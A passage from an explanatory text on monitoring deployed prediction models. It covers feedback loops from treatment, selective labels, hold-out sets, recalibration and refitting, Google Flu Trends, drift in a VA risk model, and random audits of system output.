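| What the monitor measures | P(Y(1) = 1) = 15% | P(Y(0) = 1) = 30% |
| Heart attacks | 150 | 300 |
| The monitor's report | Scores are twice the true risk | Scores are half the true risk |

The first report is wrong because it compares a prediction of Y(0) with the frequency of Y(1). The software halves the scores, the patients fall below the treatment threshold, and 150 more of them have heart attacks. The second report is correct, so the software doubles the scores, and the third round repeats the first. The review *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) lists this kind of oscillation among the risks of retraining. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes an example of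 the first round, in which a model predicts dangerously low blood pressure in sepsis patients. Doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone in time and the blood pressure holds, so the model seems to overestimate the risk.

A model's predictions can also converge as it is repeatedly updated. *Holdout sets for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe, Emerson and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a patient whose risk is 50% untreated and 10% with full treatment, and whose doctors treat more intensively when the score is higher. The score might settle at 30%, because that score leads the doctors to give a milder treatment that reduces the risk to 30%. The score is then accurate, but the patient is worse off than with full treatment.

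Good calibration after deployment can be a bad sign. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, prove that a model calibrated both before and after doctors start using it has either left treatment unchanged or changed it only where treatment makes no difference to the outcome.

The AUROC has the same problem. If the example also included 1,000 untreated patients with a 10% risk, the AUROC would be 0.66 with nobody treated. Treating the high-risk group lowers it to 0.56 because the two groups' outcomes become more alike. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain low figures like the one for Epic's first sepsis model at Michigan.

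### When people check only the flagged cases

The opposite error occurs when the output determines which outcomes people see. Suppose an insurer receives 1,000 car claims and 1,000 home claims a month and can investigate 100 of them. The true fraud rate is 10% for car claims and 20% for home claims. In a pilot study of 20 claims of each kind, investigators happen to find two fraudulent car claims and one fraudulent home claim, so the model's initial estimates are 10% and 5%.

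The insurer then investigates 100 car claims a month and finds about 10 frauds, as the model predicted. The estimate for home claims stays at 5% because nobody investigates any. A monitor would show excellent calibration while the insurer missed half the fraud it could have caught. A pilot has about a 7% chance of finding so little fraud among the home claims.

Revelas, Boldea and Werker (2025), in *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection*, report that insurers commonly select claims this way. They show that the usual formula for updating the model remains valid as long as the selection depends only on past data, but the usual strategy never selects the informative claims. They propose drawing claims at random, in proportion to their predicted chance of fraud. In the example, a third of the first month's investigations would go to home claims and find about seven frauds, which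 would raise the estimate from 5% to about 14%. Once the estimates were right, the random draw would catch about 17 frauds a month, compared with 20 from investigating only home claims. In their simulations, the estimates appeared to converge to the correct model under the random draw but could fail to under the usual strategy, though they only conjecture the general conditions for success.

Learning from selected cases can also make a model more extreme. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives a small example in which every accepted case turns out well, so retraining on accepted cases pushes the model's parameter to the highest value allowed.

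Random audits of the cases that passed also show how much the system misses. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a content-screening system that audits each passed item with a known probability and weights the audited items by 1 divided by that probability. Suppose an insurer's software flags 100 claims, of which 30 are fraudulent, and passes 900. Staff audit one in ten of the passed claims and find nine frauds. Each has a weight of ten, so the software missed about 90 of 120 frauds, or 75%. Without the weights, the miss rate would seem to be 9 out of 39, or 23%.

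If people choose the cases by judgment, the weights are unknown. For example, a judge who decides whom to release before trial may notice things that aren't in the records. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that the data may then give only a range for an algorithm's performance. A single figure requires further assumptions about how the judge chose.

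### Choosing what to monitor: a readmission model

*Monitoring the performance of machine learning algorithms that induce feedback loops* (Feng, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2023; published in conference proceedings in 2024) sets out the choices for a model that predicts unplanned readmission within 30 days. When a patient is about to leave the hospital, the model estimates the risk of readmission with and without a follow-up appointment five days later. The clinician sees the estimates and decides whether to schedule the appointment.

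The hospital originally evaluated the model on its positive predictive value and its negative predictive value, which is the share of patients predicted to stay out of the hospital who do. If clinicians give appointments mainly to high-risk patients, the observed positive predictive value will be too low and the observed negative predictive value too high. The hospital must decide which performance measure to track, and whether to let clinicians choose who gets an appointment or to have appointments assigned at random with known probabilities.

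| What should hold | Assumptions if clinicians choose | Assumptions if appointments are random |
|---|---|---|
| Average predictive values stay above set limits | Overlap, no hidden reasons | Overlap |
| Predictive values stay above set limits in each chosen subgroup | Overlap, no hidden reasons | Overlap |
| Predicted risks are not too extreme in any subgroup | No hidden reasons | None |

Overlap, or positivity, means that every kind of patient has some chance of each option. Overlap tends to fail when a model is good, because clinicians treat nearly everyone it rates as high-risk. "No hidden reasons", or conditional exchangeability, means that among patients with the same recorded information, the clinician's choice is unrelated to how they would fare. Nobody can tell from the data whether this is true.

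The first two measures require weights. A patient who had a one-in-ten chance of going without an appointment, and went without one, counts as ten patients. If clinicians choose who gets an appointment, the hospital must first run a study to estimate those chances. The third measure doesn't require this study, because it compares each patient's result with the predicted risk for the option the patient got.

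Feng and colleagues simulated a sudden change after 500 patients, in 12 settings. The change affected outcomes either with or without an appointment, for everyone or for a subgroup, and moved the risk by 10 or 20 percentage points. In the free-choice version, clinicians followed the model closely. The random version also favored the model's advice, but less strongly. By the paper's formula, a patient whose predicted risk drops by 50 points with an appointment would get one 95% of the time in the free-choice version and 73% in the random version. If that patient didn't get an appointment, they would count as 21 patients in the free-choice version but fewer than four in the random version, so the random version gives steadier estimates.

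A naive monitor that ignored the clinicians' choices was the fastest to detect the change when it affected everyone, partly because the observed positive predictive value had already dropped when the model went into use. In other settings it was among the slowest. Of the monitors that accounted for treatment, those using the third measure were consistently the most likely to detect the change, especially when it was small or affected few patients.

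Random assignment sped up detection when the change affected outcomes for patients with an appointment. It slowed detection when the change affected outcomes for patients without one, because more patients had no appointment when clinicians chose freely. It made little difference to the third measure. Feng and colleagues therefore consider it reasonable for this hospital to monitor the third measure and let clinicians choose freely.

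That conclusion depends on there being no hidden reasons. The simulation guaranteed this because its clinicians looked only at the model's output, but real clinicians also see whether a patient is frail or lives alone. The third measure is also harder to interpret, since an alarm may mean the model was poorly calibrated for some small group from the start.

### Using the patients who went untreated

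The simplest remedy is to monitor only untreated patients, whose outcomes reveal Y(0). *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2022) shows that this can detect a change in calibration if there are no hidden reasons, or if the bias they cause stays constant. Suppose that among patients with a score of 30%, doctors leave the healthiest-looking ones untreated, and 20% of those have the event. If the bias stays constant, a rise to 25% in this group indicates a five-point rise for everyone with that score. But if doctors stop relying on their own impressions, the untreated patients become more typical and their rate rises toward 30%, which can cause a false alarm. Detection also takes longer when doctors trust the model strongly, because they leave few high-risk patients untreated. If they treat 98% of 1,000 such patients, only 20 outcomes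 remain to monitor.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues warn that patients who received a score but no treatment are not enough for updating a model. A model refitted to the untreated patients in the example would estimate a risk of 20% instead of 30%. These patients can still be used to detect change, because a constant bias cancels out when a monitor compares two periods.

Weighting can correct for treatment only if some similar patients went untreated. In the heart-attack example, the hospital treats everyone above the threshold, so there are no untreated patients above it to weight. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, note that many hospitals use fixed thresholds like this. A randomized trial solves the problem, but evaluators normally use only its control group, which wastes the treated patients' data. Averaging the AUROCs of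 the two groups can favor the wrong model, because it penalizes a model for giving high ranks to the patients whom the treatment protects most. Chen and colleagues instead reweight the treated group, using estimates of each patient's risk without treatment and of the treatment's effect. In their tests, this picked the better model more reliably than using the control group alone.

A hospital can also vary the threshold. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) uses changes that hospitals make anyway. If the threshold rises from 10% to 15%, a patient with a 12% risk gets treatment before the change but not after. Choosing the threshold at random for each patient would also remove the effect of other changes over time. Varying the threshold affects only patients near it, so it puts few at risk but gives no information about the rest. If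 the threshold varied randomly between 15% and 25%, the hospital would still treat every patient with a 30% score, so it would not discover the error in round one.

### Withholding the score from a random few

*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) suggested keeping a hold-out set, a group of patients for whom nobody calculates a score. Doctors can still treat these patients, so their outcomes show the risk under ordinary care. This equals the risk without treatment only if doctors don't treat them.

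If the hospital withheld scores from 100 of its 1,000 high-risk patients and nobody treated them, about 30 would have heart attacks instead of 15. The hospital could then estimate their risk with a margin of error of nine percentage points. Halving that margin would take 400 patients and lead to about 60 additional heart attacks.

Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues calculate the best size for a hold-out set by minimizing

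total cost = k₁n + k₂(n)(N − n).

Here n of the N patients form a hold-out set and get no score, k₁ is the average cost for each of them, and k₂(n) is the average cost for a patient whose score comes from a model fitted to those n. The paper's example is a score for pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy that aspirin can help prevent. For 400,000 pregnancies over five years, the best size for the hold-out set was about 10,300, or 2.6%. Withholding the score from those women would cause about 17 or 32 extra cases, depending on which of the paper's two slightly different values for k₁ is used. These figures are only illustrative, because they rest on synthetic data and because aspirin removes 63% of the risk in the formula but leaves 63% according to the text. Under the paper's usual assumptions, a population four times as large needs a hold-out set only twice as large.

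The number of patients needed to test whether the output affects outcomes depends on the size of the effect. *Actions Have Consequences* (Gower-Winter and Krempl, 2026) proposes assigning predictions at random before deployment and comparing the outcomes. Its formula requires 60 patients per group if the predictions lower the event rate from 30% to 15%, but about 4,000 per group if they lower it only to 28%. At these sizes, the expected result only just reaches significance, so the test would miss the effect about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it takes about twice as many patients. The test also assumes the effect is the same for everyone, so it could miss the effect of an output that helps some people as much as it harms others.

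The ethical objection to withholding a score from some patients is that a doctor should use whatever helps the patient. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (Chislett, Aslett and colleagues, 2024) points out that randomized trials are usually justified by uncertainty about which option is better, and that this justification doesn't apply once a score has proved useful. Asking for consent would help, but volunteers are rarely typical of all patients, and a model fitted to them could be wrong for everyone else. Withholding the score from whole clinics chosen at random gives patients at the same clinic the same care, but care would then depend on where people live.

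Haidar-Wehbe and colleagues reply that withholding the score from a hold-out set limits the harm to a few people, while a biased update can make the score worse for the whole population. They accept that this argument fails where going without a score is unacceptable for even one patient. Chislett and colleagues judge withholding by how soon harm could follow. They find it easier to defend for a Scottish score that tells family doctors each patient's risk of emergency admission over the next year, because doctors have time and other information to act on. They reject it for Epic's sepsis alerts, with or without consent, because minutes can matter and the patients are too vulnerable to be asked. The case for a hold-out set is therefore weakest for the most urgent predictions, where an inaccurate score is also most dangerous.

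### Monitoring decisions and benefit

Hospitals that can't withhold scores can still monitor what doctors do and how patients fare. Van Amsterdam and colleagues argue that these matter more than a model's accuracy. In their example, a cancer center that offers radiotherapy to everyone adopts a survival model and begins treating only patients with slow-growing tumors, who live longer. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the center now withholds it from the patients it helps most.

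Suppose there are 1,000 patients of each kind. Before the change, 70% of those with slow-growing tumors and 50% of those with fast-growing ones survived for six months. Afterwards, the figures were 70% and 30%. The policy caused 200 more deaths, but because survival then differed more between the groups, the AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.70, and a monitor of accuracy would show an improvement.

Tracking survival would reveal the deaths, but other changes in care or in the patients could also affect a before-and-after comparison. Van Amsterdam and colleagues therefore recommend a trial in which caregivers are randomly assigned to get the model or not, and their patients' outcomes are compared. This measures the benefit of the model and the treatment together, so a poor result doesn't show which one failed.

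Decisions are quicker to monitor than outcomes. In the heart-attack example, the share of the 1,000 patients getting treatment fell from 100% to zero as soon as the software halved the scores. Monitoring the treatment rate could have raised an alarm that day, before any of the extra heart attacks.

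## Finding the cause of an alarm and choosing a repair

An alarm about the treatment rate could come from a bad recalibration, a broken data feed or a run of healthier patients, and each needs a different repair. It makes sense to start with the causes that are quickest to rule out.

| Possible cause | Check | Evidence for it | Usual repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty monitor | Rerun the monitor on stored data from a quiet period | It raises an alarm there too | Fix the monitor and leave the method alone |
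| Faulty data | Compare a few dozen records with their source | The values differ, often from one date or at one site | Fix the pipeline and rerun the affected cases |
| New definition of the outcome | Apply the old and new definitions to the same cases | The error rate depends on the definition | Restore the old definition or validate again |
| Different mix of cases | Compare error rates within groups | The groups changed size but their error rates did not | Often none, or a new threshold |
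| Changed relation | Compare predictions with outcomes among similar cases | A gap remains although the data are sound | Adjust, refit or redesign the model |

The order matters because each check relies on the earlier ones. Error rates within groups mean little if the records are wrong. *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models* cites a study by Luijken and others in which new ways of measuring the inputs disrupted a model's calibration in nine real examples. In stored data, such a change in measurement looks just like a relation shift. A new definition of the outcome does too, such as when a hospital changes how it defines sepsis.

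The timing of a change is a useful clue to its cause but doesn't prove it. Data faults often begin on the day of a software update, but they can also develop gradually, as when a thermometer drifts out of adjustment over months. Real changes can also be sudden, as when an epidemic arrives in a week.

### Splitting a rise in error

Once the data and definitions are known to be sound, the average error rate can be split into parts. It equals each group's share of cases times its error rate, added up over the groups. Suppose a hospital model's error rate almost doubles:

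| | Share before | Error rate before | Share after | Error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planned admissions | 80% | 5% | 60% | 6% |
| Emergency admissions | 20% | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| All | 100% | 8.0% | 100% | 15.6% |

With the new mix of patients and the old error rates, the average would be 0.6 × 5% + 0.4 × 20% = 11%. The change in mix therefore accounts for 3.0 of the 7.6 percentage points, and worse performance within groups for the other 4.6.

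But if the error rates change first, the average error rate with the old mix is 0.8 × 6% + 0.2 × 30% = 10.8%. Worse performance then accounts for 2.8 points and the mix for 4.8. The two answers differ because the group that grew is also the group where performance fell most. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) therefore uses the Shapley value, a rule from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. Here that attributes 3.9 points to the mix and 3.7 to performance.

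The overlap can be large. In one of the paper's set-ups, the outcome is a multiple of the input plus noise. Suppose the multiple is 2, the model has learned it exactly, the input has a mean and variance of 1, and the noise also has a variance of 1. The mean squared error is then 1. It stays at 1 if only the average input rises to 3, and rises to 3 if only the multiple changes to 3. If both change, it rises to 11. The input shift, which doesn't change the error on its own, accounts for four points of this ten-point increase.

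Some groups have no earlier error rate, such as children when the hospital opens a children's ward. *Diagnosing Model Performance Under Distribution Shift* (2023) therefore compares the old and new error rates only on kinds of cases that occur in both periods. It counts the rest of the rise in the error rate, including errors on the children, as a change in the mix of cases.

The split also depends on how patients are grouped. If emergency patients are now older, some of the rise from 20% to 30% comes from a change in mix, which dividing those patients by age would show. *A hierarchical decomposition for explaining ML performance discrepancies* (2024) divides the rise further among individual variables. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) first tests whether any subgroup got much worse, then tests whether a shift in a few variables could explain it. It flags every explanation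 that the second test does not reject. With little data, the test will reject few explanations, so the flagged ones still need to be checked.

### Adjusting the intercept

When a model still ranks cases well but its probabilities are all too high or too low, the smallest repair is to change one number. EuroSCORE predicts the risk of dying in hospital after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes its record on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland from 2001 to 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the average prediction was 5.6%. By the end, the death rate had fallen to 2.8% while the average prediction had risen to 7.6%.

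A logistic regression adds up its inputs on the log-odds scale:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = a + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …

The log-odds of 7.6% are −2.50 and those of 2.8% are −3.55, so the repair lowers the intercept a by about 1.05. This multiplies every patient's predicted odds of dying by e^(−1.05), or 0.35.

| Original risk | Adjusted risk |
|---|---|
| 2% | 0.7% |
| 7.6% | 2.8% |
| 20% | 8% |
| 50% | 26% |

Subtracting 4.8 percentage points from everyone would also correct the average, but it would give the first patient a negative risk. The shift of 1.05 is slightly too small because it reduces high risks by a smaller proportion than low ones, which leaves the adjusted average above 2.8%. In practice, software searches for the shift that makes the average prediction equal the observed rate.

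The adjustment doesn't change how patients are ranked, so it can't improve the AUROC. It changes which patients cross a fixed threshold. A surgeon who reviews every patient whose score is above 20% would now see only those whose original score was above about 42%.

### Rescaling and refitting

If high predictions are too high and low ones too low, the model needs rescaling, which multiplies all its coefficients by one number as well as changing the intercept. Refitting estimates every coefficient again. *External validation of five predictive models for postoperative cardiopulmonary morbidity* tried all three repairs on a model that predicts heart and lung complications after lung surgery, using Chinese patients:

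| | Original | New intercept | Rescaled | Refitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intercept | −2.465 | −3.119 | −3.412 | −1.914 |
| Age | 0.026 | 0.026 | 0.035 | 0.017 |
| Open-chest surgery | 0.497 | 0.497 | 0.666 | −0.917 |
| Chronic kidney disease | 0.152 | 0.152 | 0.204 | 1.543 |
| AUROC | 0.694 | 0.695 | 0.695 | 0.703 |

In the refitted model, open-chest surgery lowers the predicted risk instead of raising it, and the effect of kidney disease is ten times as large as before. But the AUROC barely changed, and its confidence interval extends about 0.06 on either side. Much of the change in the coefficients is probably noise.

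In *Validation and updating of risk models based on multinomial logistic regression*, most of the gain also came from the simpler repairs. The model predicts how an early pregnancy will develop when doctors can't yet see where it is. Its Brier score, a measure of squared error, was 0.172 on later patients. A new intercept lowered it to 0.165, rescaling to 0.158 and refitting to 0.157. The most elaborate version, which added the patient's progesterone level, reached 0.150. A formal test still selected refitting over the simpler repairs, but a hospital with fewer patients might reasonably stop at rescaling.

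*Comparison of dynamic updating strategies for clinical prediction models* found that any regular updating did better than none. Refitting never did better than recalibration (a new intercept, with or without rescaling) and often needed much more data. This finding may not apply to models whose inputs have changed in meaning. *Learning from drops*, a review of cancer blood tests, recommends recalibration when the model still ranks patients well, and re-estimating the inputs' effects when the relation between inputs and outcome differs substantially.

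Updating a model that doesn't need it can make it worse. In a simulation with a constant event rate, *Dynamic updating of clinical survival prediction models in a changing environment* found that every updating method gave worse calibration than leaving the model alone. When the event rate changed, the calibration of the model without updates worsened at each step. Updating did harm when the rate was constant because each update added sampling error to the model. For example, if 10% of patients have the event and the software adjusts the intercept to the latest 200 patients, the observed rate has a standard error of about two percentage points.

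A trigger avoids some of these needless updates. *Development and validation of self-monitoring auto-updating prognostic models of survival* describes a model for hospitalized Covid-19 patients that checked its predictions for the latest 2,000 patients after every 500 new ones. It updated only when the average gap between predicted and observed risk exceeded three percentage points. Its developers chose to rescale the model, although changing the intercept alone worked almost as well.

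### Going back, or switching off

Returning to an earlier version works when the new version caused the problem. It won't help if the patients have changed, because the earlier version will be wrong about them too. The hospital also has to keep the old version's code, settings and data pipeline working. It can't switch back without changes if the old version needs a laboratory code that is no longer used.

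A model needs redesigning when it lacks a necessary input or predicts the wrong thing. Until it is redesigned, the hospital can use a fallback or withdraw the model. During the first wave of Covid-19, one hospital temporarily disabled its sepsis alerts because the pattern of alerts had changed, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023).

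### The trouble with refitting automatically

Refitting a model every week without diagnosing the cause of an alarm can make its predictions worse. Suppose a model correctly predicts that 20% of patients will return to hospital, but a broken feed from a neighboring hospital then hides half of the returns. The recorded rate falls to 10%, and refitting lowers the predictions to match. A monitor that compares predictions with recorded outcomes would show perfect agreement, although the model now underestimates the risk by half. Refitting can also make a model underestimate risk when the records are correct, if treatment has changed the outcomes. In a simulation reported by HealthDay's *No universally effective model updating approach available in ICU setting*, a model that predicted deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after a single retraining.

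Frequent refitting also leaves no fixed model to compare against. If each weekly version may have an error rate up to half a percentage point above the last one's, the rate can climb from 10% to 36% in a year without any version failing its test. The original model should therefore keep running, unchanged, on the same cases as the new versions. It is also useful to test each version on a fixed set of old cases, since Guan and colleagues warn that updated models can lose what they learned about rare conditions and small groups of patients. One remedy is to mix old cases into the new training data.

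A replacement can first run beside the old version with its output hidden from staff. Both versions then score the same cases, which makes the comparison more precise. Suppose that among 1,000 cases the old version is wrong on 120 and the new one on 100, and that they share 80 of these errors. In the 60 cases where only one version was wrong, the new version was right 40 times and the old one 20. If the two were equally accurate, a split at least this uneven would occur only about 1% of the time. Treating the results as two separate samples of 1,000 would instead give a p-value of about 15%.

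A silent test should run long enough to include the season or the patients that caused trouble before. It can't show how staff will respond to the new output, and the outcomes during the test still reflect how staff responded to the old output.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends estimated the share of American doctor visits that were for influenza-like illness. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) already published this figure about six days after each week ended. It then revised the figure as late reports came in. Google could produce an estimate within about a day.

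Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, explain how Google and the CDC built it. They counted the 50 million most common searches in each week from 2003, selected about 45 that rose and fell with the CDC's figures, and fitted one line:

log-odds of the flu share of visits = a + b × log-odds of the flu share of searches.

Google Flu Trends opened in November 2008. Swine flu, a new strain, reached the United States the following spring, and in the first wave the correlation between Google's estimates and the CDC's figures was only 0.29. Nearly half of the search volume in the model concerned complications such as bronchitis and pneumonia, which people were searching for less than usual. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013) calculated in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* that the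 model picked up 3% of the excess illness in that wave.

Google refitted the model in September 2009 with about 160 searches, mostly for symptoms. The correlation for the first wave rose to 0.95, but the new model had been fitted to that wave. The correlation of 0.99 in the second wave is better evidence, since most of those weeks came after the refit. But Olson and colleagues found that the updated model explained 94% of the variation in the CDC's figures over the period used to fit it and only 73% afterwards. In the winter of 2012–13 it estimated the peak at 10.6% of visits when the true figure was 6.1%, and *Improving Google Flu Trends Estimates for the United States through Transformation* reports that the estimated peak came three weeks late.

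David Lazer and others published the best-known analysis of these errors in *Science* in 2014. They found that the estimates were too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from August 2011. The average error was 0.49 percentage points, compared with 0.31 for a simple model that used only older CDC counts and the time of year. Combining the two sources lowered the average error to 0.23. Official counts arrived every week, so an ordinary control chart could have detected such one-sided errors within months.

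*Google Flu Trends Still Appears Sick*, a follow-up by the same team, attributes the problem partly to changes in Google's search engine and partly to the engineers' decision not to use past CDC reports. For example, if the search page begins to suggest flu remedies, searches for them can rise even if flu cases do not. This explanation is plausible but hard to test, because Google never released the raw data (Yang and Santillana, 2015, *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO*).

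An even simpler rule also did better. Katsikopoulos, Şimşek and colleagues (2022), in *Transparent modeling of influenza incidence*, compared Google's estimates from 2007 to 2015 with a forecast that just repeated the latest official figure, and the repeated figure was more accurate. But that doesn't mean the searches were useless. Kandula and Shaman (2019), in *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, objected that most earlier comparisons had used the CDC's final figures, which nobody had at the time. They used the first published figures instead and compared three estimates of the current week. The third was a model that they refitted every week to recent CDC counts and Google estimates. These are the mean squared errors:

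| Season | Forecast from CDC counts | Google alone | Google corrected with CDC counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010–11 | 0.32 | 0.55 | 0.21 |
| 2011–12 | 0.19 | 0.36 | 0.15 |
| 2012–13 | 0.43 | 5.75 | 0.62 |
| 2013–14 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| 2014–15 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.27 |

The correction cut Google's error by 89% in the worst season and by 44% over the other four. It was the most accurate of the three in every season except the worst, when ignoring the searches would have been more accurate. Yang and Santillana's model, which also combines searches with past counts and adapts as search habits change, beat all earlier models based on Google searches. Frequent refitting worked here because the CDC's counts came from doctors and did not depend on the search engine.

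*Some models are useful, but for how long?* (2024) treats the choice between refitting and recalibrating as a trade-off between cost and accuracy, and uses Google Flu Trends as an example. It states that Google never refitted the model after 2009, but Kandula and Shaman list further revisions in August 2013 and August 2014. By their figures, the last version was not much better than the earlier ones. Google closed the service in 2015.

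### Models followed for years

Hospital models often still rank patients by risk about as well as before, even as their predicted probabilities become less accurate. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* describes a study by Davis and colleagues of models that predict acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. They built the models on patients admitted to US veterans' hospitals in 2003 and tracked the models' performance to 2012. The AUROC, which measures how well a model ranks patients, stayed around 0.75. But the injury rate fell from 7.7% of patients to 6.2%, and all the models increasingly overestimated the risk.

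Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, cite a study by Xu and others in which kidney-injury models drifted to differing degrees and updating could improve them. *A Transfer Learning Approach to Correct the Temporal Performance Drift* describes a similar test with 141,696 patients from 2010 to 2017. Models trained on the first two years got significantly worse on later patients, and refitting them with newer data helped in nearly every case. A weighted combination of an old model and a new one did better still, perhaps because it kept information that a refit on recent data alone would discard.

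The largest of these studies covers a model that the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) runs every week for more than five million people. The model predicts who will go to hospital or die within 90 days, and the VA treats the top 10% as high-risk. In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) applied the model's original coefficients, estimated from 2016 data, to 27.8 million records from five successive Decembers.

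| Scores from December | Average predicted risk | Hospitalized or died within 90 days | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 3.7% | 3.8% | 18.3% |
| 2017 | 3.8% | 3.9% | 18.7% |
| 2018 | 3.9% | 3.9% | 18.4% |
| 2019 | 3.9% | 3.1% | 15.7% |
| 2020 | 3.7% | 3.0% | 14.3% |

The AUROC stayed stable, but the false-positive rate rose between the first and last years, resulting in 18,288 more false positives. Kolla and colleagues found shifts in 19 of the inputs, such as telehealth use and laboratory results, but a version of the model without those inputs drifted just as much.

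The positive predictive value fell almost entirely because the outcome rate fell. In 2016 the top 10% included 48% of the people who later went to hospital or died. If that share had stayed the same while the outcome rate fell to 3.0%, the positive predictive value would have dropped to 14.4%, which is close to the actual value. The average predicted risk was the same in 2020 as in 2016, so a healthier mix of veterans, at least as the model measures health, doesn't explain the lower outcome rate.

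Kolla and colleagues link the drift mainly to the pandemic, but about two-thirds of the fall came between the scores of December 2018 and those of December 2019. The 90 days after the December 2019 scores ended in late March 2020. Even if the pandemic had halved hospitalizations in the last two weeks of that period, the outcome rate would have dropped by only about 8%, but it dropped by 20%. Before refitting anything, the VA would need to check whether it had changed how it recorded hospital stays.

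A new intercept would make the average prediction match the average outcome again. It would not restore the positive predictive value, because the VA uses only the ranking of veterans' predictions, which a new intercept doesn't change. The VA could flag fewer people or accept more false positives.

A model's performance does not always decline over time. Kolla and colleagues found no significant drift in any of their measures from 2016 to 2018, so a yearly refit would have corrected little. Guan and colleagues describe a study of 1.83 million hospital discharges in Maryland, in which models that predict in-hospital deaths could remain effective for more than a year after training before gradually declining.

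## Assigning people to review the system

Diagnosing an alarm, choosing a repair and switching off a model all require a person with the time and authority to do so. An organization that requires people to review a production system's output must also decide which cases they review, how many, what information they see and what they may stop.

### Random audits and triggered reviews

In a triggered review, staff check cases flagged by something such as an alarm, a complaint or an odd score, while in a random audit they check cases chosen at random. Triggered reviews find more errors per hour. If one in five flagged cases is wrong but only one in 100 unflagged cases is, a reviewer will find 20 times as many errors in flagged cases as in the same number of unflagged ones.

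But a trigger responds only to faults that somebody foresaw or noticed, so reviewers who see only flagged cases may never see other faults. Complaints can miss faults too. If the software misses a tumor on an X-ray, the patient gets a normal report and knows of no reason to complain.

This matters for a proposal to let software report normal chest X-rays in Britain, which has 30% fewer radiologists than it needs. Radiologists would still read every image that the software called abnormal, so they would find its false alarms, but nobody would read the images it cleared. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, suggest that radiologists report a random selection of the cleared images. They doubt that adverse event reports would be enough, since staff report few of the problems they have with medical devices.

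In the studies that Nash and colleagues cite, such software could catch over 99% of abnormal X-rays at settings where it cleared between 28% and 67% of the normal ones. Suppose a hospital takes 1,000 X-rays, of which 400 are abnormal, and the software catches 99% of these and clears half of the normal ones. It then clears 304 images, including four abnormal ones. If the software catches only 96% because of a new scanner, it clears 316 images, including 16 abnormal ones. A monitor that counted cleared images would show only a small rise, from 304 to 316. An audit of 300 cleared images would find about 15 errors instead of four.

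Random audits are poor at finding rare faults. If a fault affects one case in 10,000, a sample of 300 has only a 3% chance of including an affected case, however much harm the fault does. An organization therefore needs both kinds of review and must keep their results separate, as in the earlier example of the insurer.

### How many cases to audit

If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding no errors in n random cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5%:

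p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is roughly 3/n.

For 300 cases without an error, the limit is 0.99%. The auditors can rule out most error rates above 1%, but they can't conclude that the system makes no errors.

| Cases audited | Errors found | 95% upper limit on the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 0 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 0 | 1.0% |
| 300 | 1 | 1.6% |
| 300 | 3 | 2.6% |
| 3,000 | 0 | 0.1% |

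The limit depends on the number of cases in the sample and hardly at all on the number the system handles. An audit of 300 cases is as informative about a million cases as about 10,000. At five minutes a case, the audit takes 25 hours, while reviewing 10,000 cases a week would take about 21 full-time reviewers.

The calculation assumes that the auditors recognize every error. If they catch only 80% of errors, finding none in 300 cases puts the limit at about 1.25%. The calculation also assumes that the error rate stayed the same while they collected the sample. A team that audits 25 cases a week needs 12 weeks to reach 300, and a fault that began last week will have affected only a few of them. The anytime-valid monitors described earlier can use the auditors' findings as the true outcomes, so the team can react before the sample is complete.

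Auditors also learn little about small groups from a clean overall result. If 5% of patients are children, a sample of 300 will include about 15 of them. Even if the software was right about all 15, its error rate for children could be as high as 18%. To bring that limit down to 1%, the auditors would have to sample 300 children separately and find no errors.

The same problem arises when an organization runs several methods. Mayo Clinic, an American hospital group, uses 17 radiology programs that its own staff built. *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026) lists how often each one runs, and the averages add up to about 10,400 runs a week. A program that measures body composition accounts for 78% of them. A random sample of 300 runs would include about 235 from this program and probably none from a program for carotid arteries that runs four times a week. Collecting 300 outputs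 from the carotid program would take 75 weeks, so it makes more sense to check every output.

### What reviewers see

People who see the software's answer before forming their own may follow it even when it is wrong, which researchers call automation bias. The opposite habit is alert fatigue, in which staff stop responding to alerts because so many are false. According to a review of hospital AI by Conteh, Kapucu and colleagues (2026), *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, sepsis models that had too little outside testing caused alert fatigue so severe that clinicians responded less to patients who really were getting worse.

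Both habits persist because they usually give the right answer. If software is wrong in 1% of cases, a reviewer who accepts everything is right 99% of the time. At three Boston-area hospitals, Epic's sepsis model gave 24 false alerts for each true one, so a nurse who dismissed every alert unread would have been right about 96% of the time. A hospital therefore can't use how often its reviewers are right to tell whether they are paying attention.

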